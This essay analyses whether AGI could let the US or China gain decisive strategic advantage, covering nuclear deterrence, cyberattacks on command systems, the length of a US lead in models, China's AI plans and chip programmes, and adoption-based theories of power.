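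The United States had vastly better technology than the Taliban for twenty years and still lost the war in Afghanistan, largely because it was unwilling to make the sacrifices that winning would have required. Smarter decisions might have kept it out of the war or ended it sooner, but they would not have made Americans care more about the result.

The state that is behind can also disrupt the leader's efforts to turn AGI into a strategic advantage. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports Stokes's view that the lagging state could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes also recommends in his report that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. So a leader would have to protect its data centres and model weights for as long as it depended on them.

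### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues argues that a rival with nuclear weapons could almost always counter an advantage gained from AGI. Before 1945, he explains, a state could usually destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army, so safety depended on having a large army and an economy that could pay for it. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy the cities without defeating the army.

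Fearon's example is North Korea. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable power to make the Kim regime stop developing its own. If so large a nuclear advantage gives so little power, it is hard to see why the extra wealth from AGI would let either the United States or China conquer the other.

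Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size, strength and skill decide the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding after it has lost on the battlefield, and the side that cares more has an advantage. AGI might make a state much better at fighting, but it would not make that state care more about Taiwan.

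To escape the auction, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

An attacker attempting a disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as intended, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal. Fearon accepts that AGI might be extremely good at combining data from different sensors, but he doesn't see how it could work out the odds of success of an operation nobody had ever tried. He draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that tracking every weapon may be impossible for any computer because the information is incomplete and the problem is so complex.

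The defender can also make itself unpredictable. If a general chooses among several plans by tossing a coin in a private room, an AI cannot predict the result because it has no way of getting information about the toss.

A worried defender has many other options, such as adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air or hiding weapons on the seabed. Fearon passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that if AGI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the vessels that hunt them. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

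Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. An attacker could fire manoeuvring missiles whose paths change unpredictably, surround them with decoys and program them before launch so that nobody could take control of them in flight. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and a desperate state might hide small nuclear bombs inside its rival's territory in advance. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

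Some of these remedies, such as hidden bombs and missiles that nobody can recall, would make the world more dangerous than it is now, even if no state could win by striking first. Fearon claims only that states could restore deterrence, and he acknowledges that doing so could bring costly and risky arms races.

He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. But he objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He argues that if AGI had godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. This is a good reply to people who imagine a Chinese AGI with unlimited powers and an American one with much more modest powers.

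Fearon expects AGI to matter in conventional war, particularly over territory that neither side would risk a nuclear war to hold. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground.

He is more afraid of what small groups might do. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Laboratory accidents could also become more common. He also fears "mass subversion", in which individuals, groups and states use AI to spread distrust until societies can no longer act together, even to deal with AI. Reaching AGI first would be poor protection against either danger. For example, an American lead over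 China wouldn't stop a terrorist from using an American model or one that anybody can download.

Fearon ends the chapter by saying that AGI "will not" undo the nuclear revolution, but his analysis mostly supports the weaker claim that it is unlikely to, and he acknowledges that several important steps are guesses. He also says that he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims.

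### A calculation with 600 weapons

A disarming strike is difficult even if each weapon is very likely to be destroyed. Suppose a country has 600 nuclear weapons, close to public estimates of China's arsenal in 2025, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, six survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent.

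| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | about 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | about 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | about 94% |

An attack that works 99 times out of 100 against a single weapon would almost certainly fail to stop every weapon in the force. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one weapon survives, and it might destroy a city.

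The table also poses a small problem for Fearon, because it suggests that steady progress in AI could change the nuclear balance fairly suddenly. An apparently small technical improvement, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, turns a hopeless attack into one that is more likely than not to succeed.

Fearon treats a first strike and a perfect missile defence as alternatives, but an attacker could also combine a very good strike with a very good defence to achieve what neither could alone. If the strike destroys 99 per cent of the weapons and the defence stops 90 per cent of the rest, each weapon has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that none gets through is again about 55 per cent.

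The assumption of independence matters even more. A cyberattack on the command system might stop every weapon at once by blocking all launch orders. If each weapon still has a 99 per cent chance of being disabled, but all 600 share the same fate, the average number of survivors is still six. However, there is now a 99 per cent chance that no weapon survives and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. Having 600 weapons then protects the country no better than having one, and buying another 600 for the same command system would not help.

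Fearon's main reply is that the effects of such an attack would be temporary. The weapons would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before engineers restored communications. Destroying them would again require finding every submarine and launcher. However, if the enemy's communications were down for two days, the attacker could search, strike, check the results and strike again, which is much easier than destroying everything before the first retaliatory launch. A cyberattack combined with a conventional or nuclear strike is therefore a harder case for Fearon than either one alone.

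The defender can make its weapons less dependent on a single system. Fearon suggests keeping nuclear systems rigorously separate from outside networks and combining strong encryption with paper tables of random codes. A state can also give orders in advance. British prime ministers write letters telling missile submarine captains what to do if an attack wipes out the government. The letters are kept in safes, where hackers cannot alter them. But if more people can launch without a fresh order, an accidental or unauthorised launch becomes more likely.

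The attacker also could not fully test its plan. It might believe it had a 99 per cent chance of disabling the command system when the real figure was 70 per cent, which would leave a 30 per cent chance of facing all 600 weapons. When all the weapons depend on one command system, an attack is more likely to succeed, but the consequences of failure are much worse.

Fearon's argument is therefore convincing for a state with varied forces, several ways to send orders and time to repair its weaknesses. It is less convincing for a state with a small arsenal under tight central control, or during the months between an AI finding a flaw and the defender fixing it.

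### Dominance without a first strike

In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller lists four kinds of power that AGI's advocates say it could provide: irresistible attack, invulnerable defence, explosive economic growth, and tools that could manipulate a rival's political system. Fearon mainly discusses the first two. A state might use growth, persuasion or cyber operations to get its way even though its rival's missiles were still ready to launch.

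The argument from growth is probably the best reply to Fearon. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects robots to automate labour and thinks growth could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after a decade (1.30¹⁰ ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 10.3). *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that a country might gain a decisive advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

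There is some historical support for the idea that AGI would give one state a decisive advantage. An OpenAI paper on international security argues that economic shifts and general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer let merchant ships work out their longitude, but it also let European navies reach countries they couldn't reach before.

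Nuclear deterrence is of little use against an economic advantage. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but hardly to stop a rival from building better factories. The richer state could win over its rival's allies with loans and cheap medicines, buy up scarce materials and set the technical standards that other countries have to follow.

Even so, Fearon's auction would limit what the United States could demand. A nuclear-armed China could lose most of its influence abroad and still refuse to give up its government or territory. The United States would have an enormous advantage, but not the complete world domination that Bostrom's standard requires. It might eventually meet that standard if its greater wealth paid for defences that wore down China's deterrent, but China would then have a strong reason to turn to smuggled bombs and the other cheap alternatives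 Fearon describes.

Growth also takes time, so a rival would see the gap opening for years and could copy the technology, withhold materials or threaten force. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily. The lead would have to last for most of a decade, or grow by itself, as it does in some of Sytsma's simulations for RAND.

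Cyber operations would be much faster because they don't need new factories. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's armed forces. Fearon concedes that a state that could find every intrusion in its own systems and disable its enemy's systems could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a short time, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. He thinks cyberweapons might even make two roughly equal sides more cautious, because neither could be sure its own systems would work.

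A cyberweapon may stop working once the victim discovers it, and defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws. A lead in hacking is therefore more likely to decide a short campaign, such as the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, than to give a state lasting control over a large country.

Persuasion would avoid the nuclear problem, since a government that had come to agree with its rival would have no reason to fire. *The Path of Most Resistance* expects AGI's most acute effect on international security to come through information. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, and expects more scepticism and division instead. But division might be enough for a state that wanted to seize an island, since it would only need to keep Americans arguing until it was too late, not convince them that it was right. Fearon himself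 fears mass subversion, which partly supports this reply. However, the same methods would also work against the leading state, and an open society might be more exposed to them than a closed one.

### How long a lead lasts

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is currently small. In October 2026, Sullivan estimated it at about six months, the same as Kahl's estimate a year earlier.

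Both estimates are rough. The leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the true American lead may be longer. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. If that happens, comparisons based on downloadable models could make China look further behind than it is.

A rival doesn't need the best model to be dangerous. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) wants officials to measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI instead of treating everything as a race. An AI that can break into a power company doesn't lose that ability when a better one appears. Deterrence may not require the world's best model either, since a state needs one that is good enough to find the flaws in its own command system.

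How long the lead lasts depends partly on why the gap is so short. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers independently.

CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes a report by Remler and Ben Hayum on unauthorised access to American models. It argues that export controls have left China short of computing power, and that this access lets Chinese developers make gains at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible.

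Chinese developers also do original research. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described several of their advances. DeepSeek developed a design called Sparse Attention, which reduces the computing power and memory that a model needs, and other Chinese laboratories such as Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed another design that lets a model handle up to a million tokens, or pieces of text, at once while using far less computing power and memory. A company can learn a lot from a rival model's answers, but not how to build a more efficient model. So distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, although it might still account for most of the recent gains on benchmarks.

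The two explanations have different implications for how long an American lead could last. Suppose distillation saves Chinese developers six months. Cutting off their access would widen a six-month gap to a year. If it saves them only one month, the gap would grow to seven months. A follower that relies on distillation also has trouble overtaking the leader, because it is mostly learning what the leader's model can already do, while one with good research of its own might get ahead.

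### What a short lead would mean in a fast takeoff

At an ordinary pace of progress, a six-month lead is too short to build a new air force, let alone outgrow another economy. Six months would equal five years of progress at the old rate in the takeoff that Aschenbrenner imagines, but only one year at the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic.

The gap might also widen when it mattered most. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and a laboratory whose AI was rapidly improving itself might keep that AI for its own research, so followers could no longer distill from it. They could still steal the weights, which would close the gap almost immediately, so the leader's security would then matter more than its speed.

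If the follower reached the same threshold six months later, its own research would also speed up sharply, and the gap in ability would shrink again once the leader's progress slowed. The leader would be far ahead for perhaps a few months and would have to use its advantage during that time.

For most weapons, a lead of a few months in AGI is too short to give a state a decisive advantage. If a new missile takes a year to produce in quantity and a rival can design its own six months after the leader, the leader will be the only one with the missile for about six months, provided both build at the same speed. If the rival is China and it builds faster, that period might be shorter. A cyberweapon could be ready in days, so a lead of a few months would be more than long enough.

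This makes a cyberattack combined with existing weapons the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive. The leading state would use its new AI to disable its rival's command system and its missiles and submarines to destroy the targets it could find, so it would not have to wait for factories to build new weapons. But its leaders would have to recognise within a few months how far ahead they were, and then risk their own cities on a plan that nobody could test.

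## Whether China is racing to the same goal

How long an American lead would last also depends on how hard China is trying to catch up. When Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, he could have meant that Beijing's plans call for AGI, that the government is funding it, that Chinese companies want to build it, or that China would make an all-out effort once its leaders thought AGI was close. Any of these could be true without the others. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* suggests that anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI should first decide what they mean by AGI and who they mean by China.

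### What Beijing's plans call for

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which its cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025 as *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to become a fully "smart society" by 2035.

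These targets are vague. Smart devices include AI-equipped phones, connected cars and wearables, so China could get part of the way to the targets simply because people replace their old phones. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also points out that Beijing did not say how it would measure penetration.

Most of the document is about practical uses such as crop breeding, elder care and workplace safety. Chan notes in *Does China care about AGI?* that the document does not mention AGI, and that Xi Jinping didn't either when he led a study session on AI for the party leadership in April 2025. But the State Council also wants research on several possible model designs and on very large computing clusters, which would help a company trying to build AGI.

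China's *15th Five-Year Plan*, adopted in March 2026 and running to 2030, encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The newsletter issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes this wording as deliberately cautious, because it does not imply that general AI is near or express confidence in any particular route to it.

The planners wrote much more forcefully about chips. They want "unconventional measures" to bring "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other technologies. They promise only feasibility studies for very large AI computing clusters. They say China will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but list this among brain-science projects that include research on brain diseases. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably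 subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models on one index.

### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term translated as "general AI", *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal that doesn't require a Manhattan Project. A chatbot that can write a letter, translate a menu and fix a computer program is general-purpose, unlike software that only reads X-rays.

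Even specialists at the same institute have treated the Chinese term differently. CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* traces it to Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularised "AGI" in English, and says Wang meant the same concept. CSET's team, which has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, warns against making too much of the wording. But CSET's translator of an essay by the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu chose "general purpose AI" because of how Chinese writers usually use the term. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* says that the right translation depends on the context.

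The translation also affects when Beijing's interest in AGI appears to have begun. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the 2026 wording the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the same Chinese term appears in a phrase about mathematical models in China's 2017 AI plan. If the term meant AGI both times, AGI has been in Chinese plans for nine years, but Beijing still hasn't made AGI a goal if the term meant general-purpose AI in both. A reader raised the same objection to an online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

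### What the government pays for

It is therefore safer to judge a programme by what it does than by its name. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest argument that the state is pursuing AGI, and much of its evidence comes from local government. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the national science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu directs. The institute tries to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power and explore new routes to AGI, including robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

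Zhu's institute is trying to build AGI, however one translates its name. Some of the other examples look more like ordinary industrial policy. More than 300 teams entered a "general AI" competition in Anhui province, which offered subsidies to some winners that set up locally. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, mentions government-planned data centres with 1,024 AI chips. American companies are putting hundreds of thousands of such chips into theirs.

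The Jamestown Foundation also argues that Beijing sees frontier research and adoption as parts of one strategy, so AI Plus doesn't prove that China is indifferent to AGI. This is fair and fits CSET's finding that China pursues both. But the foundation also treats documents that never mention AGI as evidence that China is pursuing it. It claims that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". If a document can support the foundation's case whether or not it mentions AGI, it is hard to see what could count against that case.

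China does have one programme that resembles the Manhattan Project, but its goal is to make chips. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build a largely self-sufficient chip industry. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 per cent. Chinese foundries hope to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. A government would want those chips if it were preparing to build AGI, but also if it mainly wanted to protect its factories from American sanctions.

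### The other races that Chinese developers run

Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries and services, not to build AGI. The country's developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, while the government pushes for self-sufficiency in chips.

Efficiency matters because Chinese companies have fewer chips and less money. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the model for each piece of text. The companies also use quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed for the weights to about a quarter, though it may make the model less accurate. American laboratories use both methods too, but Chan thinks efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

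Many Chinese companies try to win users by letting anyone download their models. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But American companies still earn far more from their models, and downloads alone do not show how much value anyone gets from a model.

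Robots are the main example of AI in physical machines. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

CSET found that some Chinese researchers also see this work as a route to AGI. According to American Affairs, they tend to doubt that larger language models will lead to it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks they mostly expect AGI to arrive gradually through robots, while Americans are more likely to expect software to improve itself in a sudden burst. She suspects that people in each country imagine the route that suits what their country already has, which is factories in China and chips in the United States. If so, American officials who look only for giant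 data centres could miss a Chinese attempt to build AGI.

### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting that May, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, showed that he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal and that other Chinese companies discuss self-improving AI on earnings calls. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously.

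Such statements call for the same skepticism as American ones. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* warns that they often reflect one person's views, because the companies themselves have no agreed definition. It also reports that Zhu, who heads a state-backed AGI institute, thinks most people use "AGI" as a fundraising term. Liang was also talking to investors, but behind closed doors, and so many companies have now named the same goal that it is reasonable to believe some of them.

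This is enough for Amodei's argument, which requires only that Chinese companies would overtake American ones if the American companies slowed down too much. It does not show that China has a national project. Chorzempa says the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and build on the results. Such a company wants AGI, but its speed depends partly on how fast the American companies go.

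### Whether low compute means low ambition

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that it has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months, if both could use their full capacity.

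The 14-fold comparison exaggerates the national gap. Kahl estimated that the United States had about five times as much high-end AI computing as China. Since many leading models now take less compute to train than outsiders had thought, a Chinese laboratory might still train a good model at a site like Horinger, though it would have less capacity left for experiments and customers.

A data centre's small size is also weak evidence of what its owner wanted. China might want 20 sites the size of Colossus 2 but be unable to get the chips, or it might be content with smaller sites because it cares more about using AI in robots and hospitals.

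There is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. Epoch AI says that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Chan thinks that smuggled chips and computing power abroad have probably helped Chinese laboratories keep up. Companies would be unlikely to go to that trouble if they had enough chips. Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and technology companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

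There is also evidence that the government, at least, is choosing not to race to AGI. The State Council says in AI Plus that it wants computing power to be cheap and accessible to all, and the government promises in its five-year plan to lower the cost for small and medium-sized companies. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories. The simplest reading is that the companies are short of chips and that Beijing has so far preferred to distribute them widely.

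Beijing's preference for adoption may itself result from the chip shortage, since a country that expects to lose a race for computing power has good reason to compete on something else. A larger supply of chips would help settle the question. If China's supply doubled and most of the new chips went into larger training runs, the shortage was probably what had held it back. If most went into running existing models for factories and hospitals, Beijing's interest in adoption is probably not just a response to the shortage.

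### Signs that Beijing is changing its mind

In his CNAS report, Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese policy, which differ on whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. He concludes that China's approach may be "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the central goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and he thinks it might never be. This view is more convincing than a firm yes or no, because a large government can pay Zhu to work on AGI while most of its officials worry about factories and jobs.

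The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 may be another sign of change. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

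The draft is good evidence that Beijing considers some AI technology strategically valuable, but weak evidence that it is trying to build AGI. Beijing would have less reason to guard the technology this way if it thought of AI only as a useful tool for industry. But the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and Beijing may also want something to bargain with, since Washington restricts its own exports. The lenient treatment of open-source models suggests that China still wants foreigners to adopt its technology.

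### How talk of a race could start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025) that the race began as a fiction. He found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI, though he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. He thought the story of a race served the interests of Western companies. His claim fits what the Chinese government had published by then, but it fits the ambitions of Chinese companies less well.

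The fiction of a race could become true if Chinese officials believe what American leaders say about AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* quotes President Trump publicly calling AI perhaps "bigger than the internet" and boasting that America leads China "by a lot". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson in an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it is all over if America loses AI to China. A Chinese official who believed Bessent would have to conclude that it was all over for China if America won. Beijing might then gather its best researchers and chips into a single project, which Americans would cite as proof that they had been right to race.

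Chinese writers are paying attention to American policy. A commentary in China-US Focus treats a series of American orders and plans as a strategy for leadership in AGI. Trivium China reports that when Beijing published its five-year plan, the Central Party School's journal explained the term "extraordinary measures" by citing the CHIPS and Science Act and "Project Genesis". The Genesis Mission's comparison with the Manhattan Project may make it look like an AGI project from Beijing, although it is not one.

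The chip industry provides a precedent. China had wanted its own chips for decades, but Chan thinks American restrictions under Trump and then Biden greatly sped up the effort. Those restrictions were actions that hurt Chinese companies, and speeches might have had less effect. A national AGI project in the United States would also be an action, so it would be more likely to provoke a response than another speech about winning.

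Chinese leaders may also discount American talk about AGI. The full title of Zhu's essay calls the race "a Struggle to Control the Narrative", and Zhu argues that American stories about AI undermine confidence in other countries and draw investment to the United States. An official who agreed with him would be wary of copying the American approach. But if AI were visibly improving itself, American silence would not keep China out of a race for long. Sheehan says that Americans fit every new result into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's leaders judge the evidence without that conclusion in mind. If so, a major AI result, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, might influence them more than statements by American officials.

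### What a state-led effort would look like

Stokes wants the US government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. Chips are probably the most useful input to watch, because even a secret project would need them. Huawei expected to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. A hidden cluster of 200,000 would take more than a quarter of them, and companies such as Alibaba would notice if their orders did not arrive. Analysts could also check whether the feasibility studies for giant clusters lead to construction, especially at guarded sites with far more electricity than their customers could use.

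A government can hide a secret project's budget more easily than the people working on it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers still publish a great deal, and many Chinese companies still release their models' weights. If the best researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot stopped publishing within a few months and moved to the same city, that would be much stronger evidence of a national project than anything in the five-year plan.

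Most of these signs have ordinary explanations when they appear alone. A company may stop publishing to protect its profits, as American laboratories have done, and a chip delivery may be late only because a factory had problems. Several signs at once would be harder to explain. A change in official language would also be evidence of a race, particularly if Beijing began to write about general AI as it now writes about chips.

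Even good monitoring might give little warning of a national AGI project in China. The Chinese government could direct companies that already have the researchers, the models and most of the chips, so it would not have to start from nothing as the Manhattan Project did. A project in robotics might also look like industrial policy until quite late. American officials can therefore be fairly confident that China has no national AGI project on the scale the commission proposed, but less confident that they would have years to respond if it started one.

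## Whether adoption and industry outweigh a lead in models

Chinese planners have so far put more effort into using AI in factories and services than into building AGI. This may be the better choice if adoption and industry matter more than a lead in models, but it is a mistake that the United States can exploit if that lead decides which country becomes more powerful. Critics of the race often treat adoption and industry as one argument, but the evidence on them favours different countries. Americans seem to use AI more than Chinese people do, while China has a very large lead in manufacturing.

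### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for adoption in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its economy, whoever invented it. He rejects the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating an important new industry. Ding thinks American policymakers focused on the wrong thing in the 1980s, when they feared Japan would become the leading economic power because of its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024).

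Each trade has to adapt such a technology to its own needs. A shipyard and a printing works, for example, need different electric motors in different places. Adapting the technology takes many ordinary engineers, and a few brilliant inventors cannot replace them. Ding calls the education and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". A country with more of it can overtake the country where the technology was invented, though this may take decades.

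Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review roundtable, summarises the cases (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Britain led the first because it spread machinery across many industries, helped by trade associations and night lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the second, Germany had the top chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, and by using basic chemical processes in many industries. In the third, Japan dominated several new industries, so the leading-sector theory predicts that it should have overtaken the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this to computers spreading faster and more widely through the American economy. He also tests the link between software engineering skills and computer use in a larger sample of countries.

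Ding measures success by productivity among great powers, and he counts a country as a great power if its economy is both large and efficient. David Kang, one of the reviewers, objects that population may explain more. He argues that Japan was too small to catch the United States, whereas China has four times as many people as the United States and needs only a quarter of its output per person to match its total output. Ding replies that a large population also costs a lot to feed and govern, so total output exaggerates a country's power.

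How China's economy compares with America's depends heavily on the measure. In the early 1990s, according to Ding, Japan's total output reached 71 per cent of America's and its output per person 85 per cent. China's total output is now about 65 per cent of America's, but its population is four times as large, so its output per person is about 16 per cent. Multiplying the two figures, which is one way to combine size and efficiency, puts Japan at about 60 per cent of the American level (0.71 × 0.85) and China at about 10 per cent (0.65 × 0.16). The result may be a fair guide to which country has money to spare, but it is much less useful for judging which could build more ships in a war.

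People who cite Ding against the race do not always mention that he thinks the United States is better placed than China to develop the skills AI requires. His reason is that America is more likely to have computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy. He also told The Wire China that America is better than China at spreading key technologies. His theory therefore supports Horowitz and Kahn's advice on training and procurement, but not their fear that America is already falling behind.

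Applying the theory to AI raises some problems. Daniel Drezner complains that it identifies general-purpose technologies only in retrospect, and that few politicians will have much reason to act on it if the technologies' effects take decades to appear. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread. This is the most serious difficulty for Ding, who argues that adoption depends on having enough trained engineers. Unlike electricity, an AI system that can do an engineer's job would itself supply the skills whose shortage once slowed adoption.

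### How much better a leader's AI must be

Wider adoption can outweigh a better model. For example, if firms that use AI in country A become 30 per cent more productive but make up only 20 per cent of the economy, national productivity rises by about 6 per cent (0.30 × 0.20). If firms in country B use a weaker model and become only 20 per cent more productive, but make up 60 per cent of the economy, national productivity rises by about 12 per cent (0.20 × 0.60).

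To catch up without more users, A would need a gain of 60 per cent per user (0.12 ÷ 0.20), twice what it has now. A model six months ahead will rarely be worth that much more to an ordinary firm. An accountant who can already automate most invoices gains little from a model that can also prove theorems. Alternatively, A could keep its present model and raise the share of its economy that uses it from 20 to 40 per cent.

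If the share of the economy that uses AI rises by five percentage points a year in both countries, A overtakes B after a little over nine years. But A's better AI could speed its own adoption by connecting old databases and training staff. If A's share rises by ten points a year while B's still rises by five, then after three years half of A's economy and three-quarters of B's use AI, and both countries have gained 15 per cent. B's wider adoption gives it an early advantage, but after eight years everyone in both countries uses AI, so only the gain per user matters and A is ahead by 30 per cent to 20.

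This assumes that B never gets the better model. If B copied it in the third year and its firms soon got the same gain per user, B's total would rise to 22.5 per cent (0.30 × 0.75), above A's 15 per cent. Adoption therefore helps most when models are easy to copy.

American data provide some evidence on whether better AI speeds adoption. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of American businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, puts the share at just over 21 per cent in the second quarter, close to the slightly over 20 per cent that businesses had expected. The number of firms using AI rose only slowly during those months, even though models improved very quickly.

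But counting the firms that use AI doesn't measure how much each one uses it. A company that used AI to write one advertisement in December and to run half its business in May would count as one user both times. The count also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. If each user gained 30 per cent, the national gain would be 5.4 per cent using the first figure and 9.6 per cent using the second.

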